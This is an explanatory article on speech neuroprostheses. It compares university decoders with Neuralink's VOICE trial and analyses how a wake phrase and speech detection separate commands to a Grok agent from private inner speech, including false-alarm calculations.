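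To calculate the word error rate, researchers usually add up the errors over a whole session before dividing by the total number of words, so that a few very short sentences don't distort the result. Word accuracy, the figure that press releases usually give, is 100 percent minus the word error rate.

The score counts all mistakes equally, even though the sister needs to know the time and wouldn't miss the word "that" from the message. Calculating it also requires knowing what the person meant to say, so researchers normally measure it in a copy task, where the person tries to say a sentence shown on a screen. In free conversation, only the user knows the intended words.

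*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) gives two word error rates for comparison. Automatic dictation like that on phones gets about 5 percent of words wrong, and able speakers reading a paragraph aloud get 1 to 2 percent wrong.

### Speaking aloud, mouthing and imagining

People use "thinking words" to mean several different activities. Attempted speech means trying to speak, with or without sound, so it includes both Harrell's slurred voice and silently mouthing words. Imagined speech means saying words in your head without trying to move your mouth.

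Attempted speech gives a stronger signal than imagined speech. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports recordings from four people, in whom imagined speech produced a weaker version of the pattern for attempted speech in parts of the motor cortex. Because the patterns are similar, a decoder trained on attempted speech can use some of what it learned to decode imagined speech. But the weaker pattern is easier to lose in noise, and similar sounds are harder to tell apart.

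Imagined speech may also vary in strength. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, asked eight people in a brain scanner to repeat syllables in their heads, either softly or loudly. The louder the syllables seemed to them, the more active their speech motor areas were. The study was small and measured blood flow rather than spikes, so it doesn't show that users could improve their decoding by imagining a louder voice, though that would be easy to try.

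The difference in accuracy between voiced and mouthed speech is less clear. Willett and colleagues found error rates of 23.8 percent for voiced speech and 24.7 percent for mouthed speech. Harrell's copy tests showed a wider gap, with more than 99 percent of words correct when he used his voice and 96.5 percent when he mouthed them. Speed may account for some of that gap, because he mouthed 49.7 words a minute but voiced only 30.6, and faster speech gives the decoder fewer readings for each sound. Voiced and mouthed speech do produce different brain activity. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review, lists a study of two people in which software distinguished mouthed, whispered, normal and loud speech with 94 percent accuracy.

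Giving up the stronger signal can save users effort. Both Harrell and the woman in the Stanford study found mouthing words less tiring than using their voices. In everyday use, Harrell gradually switched from voiced to silent speech on his own, and his speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. Imagined speech might save more effort, particularly for people whose ALS has left them with little facial movement, but it also makes messages harder for software to distinguish from private thoughts.

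### Three years of university decoders

Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* dates the first working decoder for a person with speech paralysis to 2021. That decoder had a 50-word vocabulary. According to *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, its user typically reached 15 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong.

Two much faster systems followed in August 2023. Willett and colleagues at Stanford reached 62 words a minute with a 125,000-word vocabulary. A team at the University of California, San Francisco reached 78 words a minute with electrodes on the surface of the brain and a 1,024-word vocabulary. Both systems still got about one word in four wrong, and both needed a lot of training. The Stanford participant tried to say 260 to 480 sentences at the start of each test day, and collecting the data and training the decoder took 140 minutes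 a day on average.

Harrell's first session, also in August 2023, went far better. After 30 minutes of training on a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got almost every word right. The team left the first test out of the results because he cried with joy when his words appeared on the screen, and they stopped to let him and his family celebrate. At the second session, they switched to a 125,000-word vocabulary, and with another 1.4 hours of training data, the word error rate was 9.8 percent. Over the final five test sessions, more than eight months after surgery, the error rate averaged 2.5 percent at 31.6 words a minute.

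Harrell had twice as many electrodes in the speech area as the Stanford participant. Willett and colleagues had estimated, by leaving electrodes out of their analysis, that each doubling would cut the word error rate by 43 percent. That would have lowered the rate from 23.8 percent to about 14 percent, so the extra electrodes explain only part of the improvement. Array placement, better training methods and stronger language models probably explain much of the rest, and differences between the two people may too.

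### Harrell at home

All of these results came from sessions with researchers present. Card and colleagues' 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine* describes Harrell's use of the system after his caregivers began connecting the equipment themselves on the 281st day after surgery. Setup took about 20 minutes, and he could then use the system for up to 19 hours without further help. He used it on 364 of the next 397 days and kept a full-time job.

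The paper's main figures are 3,800 hours of home use, 56 words a minute, more than 99 percent accuracy in tests and 92 percent in daily life. All are correct, but they come from different conditions and measure different things.

The 3,800 hours include time when the system was on but idle. Harrell communicated 1,960,163 words, which would take about 580 hours at 56 words a minute, or roughly 15 percent of the total. That share is plausible for someone who leaves the system on all day. The paper describes all 3,800 hours as use without researchers, but its daily averages suggest that around 300 came from earlier sessions with a research assistant present.

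He reached 99 percent word accuracy in the copy task while using his voice at about 31 words a minute. He did not reach that accuracy at 56 words a minute. The silent test is closest to his everyday way of speaking, and in it he got 96.5 percent of words correct at about 50 words a minute.

The 92 percent isn't word accuracy at all. After each sentence Harrell rated the result, and 92 percent is the share of his 183,060 sentences that ended up at least mostly correct:

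| Harrell's rating | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Wrong at first, then corrected by him | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect (the remainder) | 7.7% |

The decoder got a little over half of his sentences exactly right the first time. He marked strictly, rejecting "cats" for "cat", and he often ran several sentences together, which made each utterance longer and more likely to contain a mistake. He chose "mostly correct" when about two thirds or more of the words were right. One sentence he marked this way was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A reader couldn't tell which part was wrong, because the language model produces fluent English whether or not the words are right.

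This is good enough to be very useful in conversation, because the listener can ask Harrell to clarify and he can fix a word with his eyes or the cursor. In remarks released by UC Davis Health (2026), he said the system lets him "communicate more in my natural way" than any other technology he has tried. The decoder also trained on sentences he marked as correct and kept adjusting in the background, so he needed at most 20 practice sentences at the start of a day.

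He could also operate his computer. His arrays are in the speech area, but the team found enough hand-related activity there to run a cursor at 2.9 bits per second. To look something up, he would turn the cursor on with his eyes, steer it to the search box, say the words and paste the decoded text. He chose every click himself, a task the October prototype gives to Grok.

Wires through the skin connect Harrell to a cart of computers, and he can't take the system out of the house. Card and colleagues also caution that one man's results may not apply to other people or other kinds of electrode, which limits any comparison with Neuralink's threads.

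### The VOICE study

Neuralink started its own speech trial two years after Harrell's operation. Syfrah (2025), which reproduces the registry entry, lists a target of six participants aged 22 to 75 and a single site, the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas. Participants must have a stable caregiver and be able to communicate in English. The trial has no comparison group.

The trial's primary outcomes are the proportions of participants who have an adverse event related to the device, or to the procedure, within 12 months of implantation. The trial also tracks how well the implant works for up to 48 months, as a secondary outcome listed in the entry as "preliminary efficacy". The trial could therefore meet its main aim without showing that anyone communicates better.

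Kenneth Shock received his implant in January 2026. Basenor's *Neuralink Helps ALS Patient Speak Again in His Own Voice* calls him the second VOICE participant and describes a system that, like the university systems, turns neural signals into phonemes and then into words. Neuralink built his synthetic voice from recordings made before his diagnosis.

Attempted and imagined speech produce similar activity in the motor cortex, so moving the participant from spoken to mouthed to imagined sentences may have helped train the decoder as well as helping with timing. The decoder can learn the phonemes from the stronger signal of attempted speech, then adapt to the weaker signal of imagined speech. Neuralink has not said whether it reused the decoder's weights from one stage to the next or how much accuracy was lost between stages.

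Neuralink showed Shock using the system in a video on 24 March. The voice reportedly came seconds after he formed the sentence, although Wyde, a newsletter, wrote that processing could take minutes. A delay of seconds would be normal for a system that, like Harrell's, waits for the end of a sentence before choosing the final words, but a delay of minutes would rule out ordinary conversation. Neuralink has not published a paper that would show which account is correct.

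A second video, released in September, shows Terry, a man with ALS. Press accounts number him differently. Quintet (2026), in *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words*, calls him the third participant in VOICE, while Darth Sahara (2026), in *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова*, calls him the second participant with ALS. They can both be right if Shock was the second person in the trial, Terry was the third, and the first had a stroke or a spinal cord injury, which the trial also accepts. This is the simplest reading, but none of these accounts gives the first participant's diagnosis.

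In the headline, Darth Sahara also describes the September video as Neuralink's first demonstration of imagined speech turning into words. That claim is doubtful unless Shock's March demonstration relied on mouthing, because he had already trained on imagined sentences by then.

### Seventy-five words a minute

On 28 October 2026, the day before it published the Grok prototype, Neuralink released its first performance figures for VOICE. One participant had reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with a word error rate of 5.8 percent and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) puts the error rate at about one word in 17. Nader Pouratian, who leads the study, had presented the data at the annual meeting of NEALS, a network of ALS researchers.

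Set beside the university results, the figures look strong:

| System | Words a minute | Word error rate | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000 |
| San Francisco team, 2023 | 78 | 25.5% | 1,024 |
| Harrell, 2024 | 31.6 | 2.5% | 125,000 |
| Harrell, 2026, using his voice | 30.6 | under 1% | 125,000 |
| Harrell, 2026, mouthing | 49.7 | 3.5% | 125,000 |
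| Neuralink, October 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000 |

If Neuralink used a similar test, its participant was about 50 percent faster than Harrell when mouthing, with somewhat more errors. Harrell's scores also come from long after his surgery. At his second session, his word error rate was 9.8 percent with a vocabulary of the same size. Neuralink benefited from three more years of progress in decoders and language models, much of it published by the university teams, but 5.8 percent is still a very good result for a first week.

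The N1's 1,024 electrodes may have helped. If the Stanford estimate held up to 1,024 electrodes, increasing the number from 256 would cut errors to about a third of their previous level. Nobody has shown that it does, and many electrodes in Neuralink's earlier patients recorded nothing useful.

The main unknown is whether the tests were similar. 江流川 points out that Neuralink has not said whether 75 words a minute was the average or the peak, whether the sentences were set in advance, or how accurate the system is in free conversation. A short burst on practised sentences could produce the same numbers as a long test on new ones, but only the long test would be a good guide to daily use. Willett and colleagues ensured that none of their test sentences had appeared in training.

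Harrell's early 9.8 percent had a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.1 to 16.0 percent because the team had scored only a limited number of sentences, and Neuralink's 5.8 percent could be just as uncertain. "First week" is also ambiguous, because IT之家 counts from implantation in its headline but from first use in its text. The two dates may be weeks apart, as Harrell's team began recording 25 days after surgery.

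It is also unclear which kind of speech produced the record score. 江流川 describes the participant as attempting to speak, and the score may well come from mouthed words. If so, we can infer little from it about the accuracy of decoding imagined speech, which Shock used to call Grok and which produces a weaker signal.

A first week can't show whether the decoder will last. IT之家 lists stability and long-term results among the things Neuralink has not disclosed. The physician זרחין (2026) argues in *השבב של מאסק החזיר לחולה ALS את הקול* that the real test of such implants takes years. If threads moved, a speech decoder would probably be affected more than Arbaugh's cursor was, since it has to separate 39 sounds. ALS also progresses, so the way a participant attempts speech may change while the decoder is in use.

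Neuralink has to report the results of its VOICE trial by 31 October 2029, according to *NCT07224256* on FDAAA TrialsTracker, a site that tracks reporting deadlines for American trials.

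## How the system tells a command from private thought

A speech decoder can get every word right and still pass on something the user never meant to send. For example, a user might read an email from a shop and think "I should cancel that order". If the decoder runs all the time and sends its text straight to an agent, the agent may cancel the order. Keyboards don't have this problem because users have to press keys to enter text.

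Engineers can put a gate between the decoder and the agent, a condition the user must meet before any words go through. The simplest gate is a button. Until October, Kenneth Shock had to press one before he spoke and again when he finished, according to 凤凰网. This kind of gate rarely opens by accident, though a stray thought between the two presses can still get through. Pressing the button can also take great effort for someone with ALS.

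Software can replace the button by detecting from brain activity when the user is trying to speak. That saves effort, but it only distinguishes speech from silence. A user who tells a friend "I should cancel that order" is trying to speak but isn't giving the agent a task. A wake phrase marks the words after it as a command. The software then has to detect that phrase in a noisy signal all day without triggering by mistake.

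Гоменюк (2026), in *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok*, reports that Neuralink built prototypes of both software gates during a three-day hackathon. How well such gates can work depends on how much motor cortex activity differs between a deliberate command and a private thought.

### What imagined words look like to the electrodes

The most detailed evidence comes from *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, which Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford and several other universities published in *Cell* in August 2025. All four participants had electrode arrays in the precentral gyrus. Two were Casey Harrell and the woman with ALS from the 2023 Stanford study. The other two were a 52-year-old woman who had lost clear speech to a brainstem stroke about 19 years earlier, and a 33-year-old man with ALS who was on a ventilator and could move only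 his eyes.

The team used seven short words that share no phonemes, such as "kite" and "choice". Participants tried to say each word, mouthed it, imagined it, heard a recording of it or read it silently. When they imagined a word, they concentrated on the mouth movements, on their own voice or on someone else's. A simple classifier then identified the word from half a second of brain activity. For the Stanford woman, the classifier was right 97.9 percent of the time when she tried to speak and 72.6 percent when she imagined the mouth movements, compared with 14.3 percent for guessing. Her brain activity patterns for different words were about half as far apart when she imagined the words as when she tried to say them.

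The classifier also recognized words that the woman who had had a stroke only heard. It identified 92.1 percent of them, compared with 80 percent of the words she tried to say. A decoder that runs all day might therefore pick up other people's speech through the user's brain. If a visitor says "Hey Neuralink", the user's motor cortex may produce something like the pattern for saying it. Kunz and colleagues did not test whether a recording could set off a wake phrase, though this would be easy to test.

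The team did find a difference that a gate could use. They mixed attempted and imagined words at random within the same session, because firing rates drift over time and could otherwise create a false difference between the two. They then averaged the activity for all the attempted words (call the result A) and for all the imagined words (I). The direction from I to A is what the paper calls the motor-intent dimension. Any new recording x gets a score along it:

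motor intent = x · (A − I) / |A − I|

A high score means that the brain activity looks like an attempt to speak, whatever the word. In all four people, the activity for attempting and imagining the same word differed about as much as the activity for two different words, or more. When the team removed this dimension from the data, the classifier still identified the words about as well but confused attempted words with imagined ones much more often. The man who could move only his eyes showed the same separation, though an observer could not have told whether he was attempting a word or imagining it.

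### Decoding whole imagined sentences

Three of the participants also used a real-time decoder for imagined sentences. The team trained it on up to an hour of imagined speech and on older recordings of attempted speech. With a 50-word vocabulary, word error rates were 14 percent for Harrell, 24 percent for the Stanford woman and 33 percent for the woman who had had a stroke. The team also tested a 125,000-word vocabulary with Harrell and the woman who had had a stroke, and the rates ranged from 26 to 54 percent. Each of these tests had only 15 to 29 sentences, so the rates are rough, but they are far worse than the 3.5 percent Harrell achieved when mouthing words.

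The participants nevertheless preferred imagining speech to attempting it, because it took less effort and looked more natural. Frank Willett, the study's senior author, quotes Harrell as saying that attempting to speak is "like you're stuck in quicksand". Willett's slides, *Implantable BCIs for Restoring Communication*, also give a speed of 146 words a minute for imagined speech, close to ordinary conversation, with 29 percent of words wrong from a 50-word vocabulary. Users therefore have good reasons to want a decoder for imagined speech, even though such a decoder is the most likely kind to pick up private thoughts.

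Training a decoder only on attempted speech doesn't guarantee privacy. When researchers tested such a decoder on imagined sentences, it decoded them more accurately than chance for all three participants.

### Words nobody asked for

In those tests, the team told participants to imagine words. Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that arose on its own.

The Stanford woman saw three arrows, such as up, right, up, remembered them for a moment, and then moved a joystick in that order. Many people would do this by repeating "up, right, up" in their heads. Classifiers could use activity in her speech area during the wait to distinguish the directions at each of the three positions better than chance. They could not do so when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she had to redraw a three-line shape, which is easier to remember as a picture. They did better when the team asked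 her to memorise the arrows in words than when she memorised them visually. These results suggest that the activity came from words in her head, since a plan to move her hand would have shown up in the other tasks too. The effect was weaker in the woman who had had a stroke.

In a second experiment, she and Harrell counted the shapes of one kind and colour in a grid of 100. The team ran the recordings through a decoder that could output only the numbers from one to twenty, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on. With the ordinary 125,000-word language model, the decoder picked up much less of the counting. It produced an average of 0.45 number words per count for Harrell and 2 for her, although every count ran to at least ten.

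The last experiment came closest to testing free thought. The two participants read prompts such as "think about your favorite quote from a movie", mixed with instructions to clear their minds. For Harrell, the decoder produced an average of 22.3 words on verbal prompts and 5.8 when he tried to think of nothing. For the other participant, the averages were 9.3 and 4.6. Most of the decoded text was gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase, and the team chose not to publish it because they couldn't tell whether it matched what the participants had been thinking.

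For an agent, the gibberish may matter more than the privacy leak. A decoder that produces about five words when the user is trying to think of nothing needs a gate, even if it never decodes a real thought correctly.

Antipov (2026) writes in *Grok начал получать команды от мозга. Neuralink показала экспериментальный интерфейс будущего* that Neuralink trains its system to recognise particular intentions. This offers limited protection, because a decoder trained on deliberate speech can also respond to unintended speech. However, the Stanford-led team could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought.

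### Training the decoder to stay silent

Kunz and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, which they call "imagery-silenced" training, adds imagined sentences to the training data. An imagined "I need good music" is labeled as silence, while the same sentence keeps its phoneme labels when the speaker attempts to say it. The network then has to learn to distinguish imagined from attempted speech, and it can use the motor-intent dimension to do so.

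With this training, the decoder remained about as accurate on recorded attempted speech and rarely produced anything for recorded imagined speech. The team had not yet tried it in real time. They note that Harrell's original decoder already had high specificity without this training, so the leak may be small in some attempted-speech systems.

This remedy works only if the user gives commands by attempting to speak. If the command is itself imagined, a decoder trained this way would discard it along with the private thoughts. The software would then have to separate deliberate inner speech from the ordinary kind, and the study did not identify a neural signal that does so. The loudness effect that Cohen and Zhang found might help if users "shouted" commands internally, but private thoughts may also be loud.

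### An imagined password

The second remedy was a keyword for imagined speech. The decoder showed nothing unless the user first imagined saying "chittychittybangbang", which the team chose because it has a complex sequence of sounds and rarely comes up otherwise.

The researchers tested the keyword with the Stanford woman in December 2024. She imagined 40 sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, once with the keyword in front and once without. A trial counted as a success if the system produced text after the keyword, or produced nothing when there was no keyword. The system succeeded in 79 of 80 trials, or 98.75 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 93.23 to 99.97 percent).

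Once the keyword had unlocked the decoder, though, 43.45 percent of the words that followed were wrong. The keyword was easier to recognise partly because it has 14 phonemes in a distinctive order, so the software could miss a few and still find it. The team also made it easier to recognise by training the language model on every sentence twice, once with the keyword in front, so that the model treated the keyword as equally likely to be present or absent. That matched the test, but in daily use a person would imagine the keyword far less than half the time.

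Willett calls the method "password protection" and describes user agency as "a solvable engineering problem". The experiment is a good start, but it had one participant, and in the trials without the keyword she was imagining short sentences from a screen. Nobody has published a test of an imagined keyword over a day of memories, worries, songs and conversations.

"Hey Neuralink" has about ten phonemes, enough to be fairly distinctive but fewer than the Stanford keyword. Someone in a Neuralink trial probably says "Neuralink" often, so the software depends on the "Hey" to separate a command from talk about the company.

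The Stanford keyword unlocks decoding, so nothing appears without it. Shock, however, can use his decoder for conversation and phone calls without a wake phrase, so "Hey Neuralink" seems to determine only where the words go. His main protection against unintended decoding is therefore the software that detects when he is trying to speak.

### Neuralink's neural voice activity detection

Phones and video-call programs have long used voice activity detection, which uses a microphone signal to detect whether someone is talking. Neuralink's version, neural voice activity detection, uses only brain activity. 凤凰网 describes a program that constantly monitors the stream from the implant and classifies it as rest or preparation to speak. Neuralink's phone app, Bloom, starts decoding when the program detects preparation and stops when the user finishes. Губайловский, in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink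 показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, also says that the program turns the decoder on and off in place of the button.

Neuralink has not published the method. A standard design would work like a cursor's click decoder, but use the spike counts x(t) to estimate the probability that the user is trying to speak:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x(t) + b))

The weights w and the constant b come from training on recordings labelled as speech or rest. The software might start decoding when p stays above 0.9 for five slices and stop only after p has stayed below 0.3 for a full second. Using two thresholds keeps the decoder from repeatedly switching on and off when p stays close to one value.

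凤凰网's claim that decoding starts within milliseconds is probably imprecise. If the slices last 20 milliseconds, as in Harrell's decoder, five of them take a tenth of a second. That delay could cut off the start of "Hey". Engineers can avoid this by keeping about the last second of recordings in memory and starting the decoder from there.

Stopping is harder to get right because people pause mid-sentence. If the software stops too soon, it cuts a task short, and if it waits too long, the user's next private thought may become part of the instruction.

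The press accounts give no figures for how often the detector starts by mistake, how often it misses an attempt to speak or how long it takes, and they don't cover how it treats private inner speech. Both 凤凰网 and Antipov describe it as choosing between speaking (or preparing to speak) and silence. Someone rehearsing a shopping list in their head is doing neither, but the detector still has to classify that activity as one or the other.

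How the system separates commands from private thought depends partly on what Shock does when he gives a command, and the accounts differ. 凤凰网 says he imagines saying the words, while Antipov refers to brain signals connected with an attempt to pronounce them. If he attempts to speak, the detector can probably use something like the motor-intent dimension, and most private thoughts shouldn't turn on the decoder. If he only imagines speaking, his commands are much closer to his private thoughts. Neuralink could measure how often private thoughts turn on the decoder by having him count shapes or recall song lyrics, as in the Stanford-led study.

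### Two ways to find a wake phrase

One way to detect "Hey Neuralink" is to have a short piece of code check whether a decoded sentence begins with the phrase. The Stanford-led team used this method, suppressing all output unless the language model produced the keyword.

This needs almost no new training, and the engineers can change the phrase by editing a line of code and adding any new word to the decoder's vocabulary. The words after the phrase are also already decoded and ready to pass on. But the method inherits the decoder's mistakes. If each word has a probability e of coming out wrong, and the errors are independent, an exact match on two words succeeds with probability

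(1 − e)²

At Neuralink's reported error rate of 5.8 percent, the decoder would get both words of the wake phrase right about 89 percent of the time. At 26 percent, the best large-vocabulary result for imagined speech in the Stanford-led study, that falls to 55 percent. Engineers can raise these figures by making the phrase more likely in the language model or by accepting near misses such as "hey neural link". Both changes also make the system more likely to mistake other words for the phrase.

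Text matching also poses a privacy risk. The decoder must already be running to find the phrase, so the software may turn some private inner speech into text, even if it deletes that text a moment later.

One option is a separate detector trained on the neural pattern of the wake phrase. It processes a moving window of a second or two and outputs the probability that the user has just said or imagined "Hey Neuralink". Smart speakers work similarly, with a small program that recognises the wake word and a larger one that starts only afterwards. The detector can be small enough to run constantly on little power, and it doesn't need to turn the user's other thoughts into text.

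The wake-phrase detector needs its own training data. The user would have to repeat the phrase many times, at different speeds and on different days. The engineers would also need hours of recordings without the phrase, including conversation, rest and private thought, so that the detector learns what to ignore. Changing the phrase would mean collecting new examples. As brain activity drifts, the detector would need recalibrating along with the main decoder.

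Neuralink has not said which method it uses. Antipov writes that the program recognises the relevant brain activity, converts it into a command and passes it to the agent. That description fits either method. Text matching seems more likely because Shock's decoder already produced text and engineers built the prototype in days.

### Ten false wakes a day

Even a very accurate detector can produce a lot of false alarms if it runs all day. Suppose the software checks for the wake phrase ten times a minute while the user is awake, for 16 hours:

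10 × 60 × 16 = 9,600 checks

If the system checks for the wake phrase 9,600 times in a 16-hour day and wrongly finds it in 0.1 percent of those checks, the agent wakes by mistake 9.6 times a day, or about once every hour and 40 minutes. The harm depends on what the agent does next, but about ten interruptions a day would be tiresome even if it did nothing.

The detector's accuracy can hide this. Suppose the user gives 20 commands a day and the software catches 19 of them. With one miss and about ten false alarms in 9,620 checks, it is 99.9 percent accurate. Yet about ten of the roughly 29 times it wakes the agent are mistakes, or one in three. A detector that never woke the agent would be 99.8 percent accurate on the same day. The two scores are so close because nearly every check is an easy one with no wake phrase in it.

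The Stanford-led test included the keyword in half its trials, so its 98.75 percent accuracy does not predict accuracy on a normal day. Only 40 trials lacked the keyword. If the single error was a false alarm, the false-alarm rate was 2.5 percent, which would mean 240 false wakes over 9,600 checks. If it was a miss, there were no false alarms, but a true false-alarm rate of 7 percent would still give that result about one time in twenty. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, a team would need about 3,000 consecutive checks without a false alarm. At ten checks a minute, that would take five hours, although a convincing test would cover several days of ordinary life.

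The number of false wakes depends on how often the detector checks for the phrase, as well as on its error rate per check. A detector that checked every 80 milliseconds, as often as Harrell's decoder produces new probabilities, would make 720,000 checks in 16 hours. False wakes wouldn't rise in proportion, because neighbouring checks use nearly the same data and tend to go wrong together. Even so, the error rate per check would have to be far lower than 0.1 percent to keep false wakes rare. False wakes per hour is a more useful figure, but Neuralink has not published one.

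Engineers can reduce false wakes by raising the threshold for accepting the phrase, at the cost of more misses. They can also check less often, by looking for the phrase only while the user is trying to speak. If N is the number of checks without a gate, s the share of the day spent in intended speech, q the share of the remaining time when the gate opens by mistake and f the false-alarm rate per check, then

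false wakes = N × (s + (1 − s) × q) × f

Harrell spoke for roughly 15 percent of the time his system was on. With that share and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the results are:

| When the software looks for the phrase | Checks a day | False wakes a day |
|---|---|---|
| All the time | 9,600 | 9.6 |
| Only during intended speech | 1,440 | 1.4 |
| During intended speech and 2% of the remaining time | 1,603 | 1.6 |
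| During intended speech and half of the remaining time | 5,520 | 5.5 |

The last row shows what might happen if the gate treated most inner speech as intended and the user had a busy inner monologue. The other gated rows are probably optimistic too, because the two kinds of error tend to coincide. Strong, clear inner speech is most likely both to open the gate by mistake and to make the software detect a wake phrase. The gate also blocks some real commands. If the gate and the phrase detector each catch 95 percent of real commands independently, about one in ten fails and the user has to repeat it.

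## What Neuralink showed in October 2026

The wake phrase came out of a 72-hour visit to Kenneth Shock's home. WATTBA's *Man met ALS belt met zijn vrouw via hersenimplantaat van Neuralink* (2026), which lists Neuralink's post among its sources, describes engineers moving in with Shock and his wife, Cheryl, and working at the couple's dining table. The engineers tried more than 30 versions of the software, making changes as Shock and Cheryl gave feedback. Neuralink published the results on 29 October.

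Thirty versions in 72 hours is about one every two and a half hours. Neuralink estimates that the visit saved two to three weeks of ordinary development. That is believable, because engineers in a trial normally change the code and then wait for the next session with the participant to find out what is wrong with it. At the dining table, they could find out in minutes. But the pace left little time for testing. 凤凰网 counts eight new features, or about four versions each, and software is still rough after four versions in three days.

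The date of the visit is uncertain. 凤凰网 places it a few days before publication, but WATTBA and Antipov both report that engineers kept improving some of the features in the weeks afterwards. The visit therefore probably took place earlier in the autumn or before, and the video may show newer code than the engineers wrote at Shock's house. Neither WATTBA nor Antipov says whether the engineers improved the Grok prototype.

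Most of the other features help Shock talk to people. He can dictate into any iPhone app through a special keyboard, which offers a few likely replacements when the decoder gets a word wrong. He can also start speaking from the lock screen, where the Bloom app stays visible. On phone calls, Bloom used to play his synthetic voice through a loudspeaker, but it now feeds the voice straight into the call, so it sounds clear and has no echo. An optional announcement tells the other person that he is using an assistive device. He tried this on a call to Cheryl, whom he had got to know over the phone years before, and 凤凰网 suggests that the engineers had written the code that same morning. He can also watch a live display of his brain signals to see which ways of imagining words produce the most activity. He has also used Bloom to order a coffee at a café.

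### One command from start to finish

Suppose Shock is at his computer and imagines saying "Hey Neuralink, open YouTube". This wording is an example, because no press account gives his actual words. The table follows the command through eight stages. "Stated" means press accounts report the information from Neuralink's post or video, "inferred" means it follows from how similar systems work, and "undisclosed" means none of the accounts covers it.

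| Stage | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined phrase | Shock imagines the wake phrase and the task while the implant records | Stated |
| Speech detection | Software detects that he is trying to speak and starts the decoder | Stated as a feature, inferred for Grok commands |
| Decoded text | The decoder turns brain activity into words | Stated for conversation, inferred for Grok commands |
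| Wake phrase | Software recognises "Hey Neuralink" | Stated, method undisclosed |
| Task extraction | Software separates "open YouTube" from the wake phrase | Inferred |
| Handoff | The Grok agent receives the task | Stated, format undisclosed |
| Agent's actions | Grok operates the computer | Stated, method undisclosed |
| Result on screen | YouTube appears | Stated, any report back to Shock undisclosed |

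According to WATTBA, the signal comes from the part of the brain that controls the speech muscles. If so, Neuralink's threads are in much the same region as the arrays Casey Harrell received in the Davis trial.

Speech detection and the wake phrase are separate features, and it is unclear from the accounts whether they worked together in the Grok demonstration. The engineers built both during the same visit, so they may have been connected, but Shock or an engineer could also have started the decoder by hand just before the command. In that case, the software would only have had to find "Hey Neuralink" in a recording a few seconds long that almost certainly contained it. That is far easier than listening for the phrase all day without waking the agent by mistake, so the demonstration may not have tested the hardest part.

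The claim that Shock can give Grok any task he likes is also an inference. The accounts describe the wake phrase followed by a task, which suggests free wording, and his decoder already handles ordinary conversation. However, engineers short of time could have trained a classifier to recognise a handful of fixed commands, such as "open YouTube" and "play music". This would work better with a weak signal, because the software would only have to choose among a few patterns. A video of one task would look the same either way. Free wording is still more likely, because the decoder already existed and a list of commands would have needed its own training data.

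When users can word the task freely, the software can extract it just by deleting "hey neuralink" from the decoded text. It could also send Grok the whole sentence, since a language model could easily ignore the greeting.

A pause in the middle of a task could change what Grok does. If Shock imagines "play the news at half volume" and pauses after "news", a program that acts at once will start the news at full volume. Grok could also act on a wrong word if it starts before the decoder settles on its final wording, which typically takes Harrell's system 1.8 seconds.

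凤凰网's claim that the phrase wakes Grok instantly can't be literally true of the whole process, because waiting takes time. At 75 words a minute, the speed Neuralink reported for one VOICE participant, the four words of "Hey Neuralink, open YouTube" take 3.2 seconds. If the speech detector then waits for one second of silence and the final decoding takes as long as Harrell's, Grok would receive the task six seconds after Shock began imagining it and almost three seconds after he finished. None of the accounts gives the delay, so Neuralink's system may be faster or slower than this.

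The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026) describes an earlier demonstration, in September, in which a participant started the system, thought of a phrase and confirmed it before the synthetic voice spoke. The article identifies him as Shock, although other accounts of Neuralink's September video name Terry. The new speech detection now starts the system, but Neuralink has not disclosed whether a Grok command still needs confirmation. If it does, Shock can read the decoded task before the agent acts on it. If it doesn't, he may first learn of a decoding error from what happens on his screen.

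The accounts also don't explain what happens after the agent finishes. If Grok needed to ask which of two videos Shock wants, for example, he could answer by imagining "Hey Neuralink" again, or the software could treat whatever he says next as the reply. Repeating the phrase would be tedious in a long exchange, but without it, nothing would mark his words as meant for the agent.

### What the agent receives

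The handoff is where decoded words become the agent's instruction. Grok could receive plain text, text with the decoder's alternatives and their probabilities, or the brain recordings themselves.

Grok receives "open youtube" as plain text and handles it exactly as if Shock had typed it.

Text with alternatives would also give Grok the candidate sentences that the decoder scored but did not choose. If the scores are logarithms of probabilities, software can turn the score sᵢ of each candidate into a probability by comparing it with all the others:

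P(i) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Suppose Shock imagines "play the blues" and the decoder gives these made-up scores:

| Candidate | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| play the news | −4.0 | 56% |
| play the blues | −4.3 | 41% |
| pay the dues | −6.8 | 3% |

The decoder picks "play the news". If Grok received only that text, it would put on the news, with no sign that another candidate had come close. Given the full list, it could choose the blues because a music program was open, or it could ask the user. Neuralink's software probably has such a list already, because its new keyboard offers likely replacements for wrong words. Passing the list to Grok would take little extra work.

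Sending brain recordings would take much more work. If the software counts spikes on 1,024 electrodes 50 times a second, as in a typical decoder, the 3.2 seconds of "Hey Neuralink, open YouTube" produce 163,840 numbers. A general-purpose language model could not interpret them, because nothing in its training relates Shock's neurons to words. Engineers would have to train another network to convert them into a form the model could use. That network would in effect be a second speech decoder, trained on only one man's recordings.

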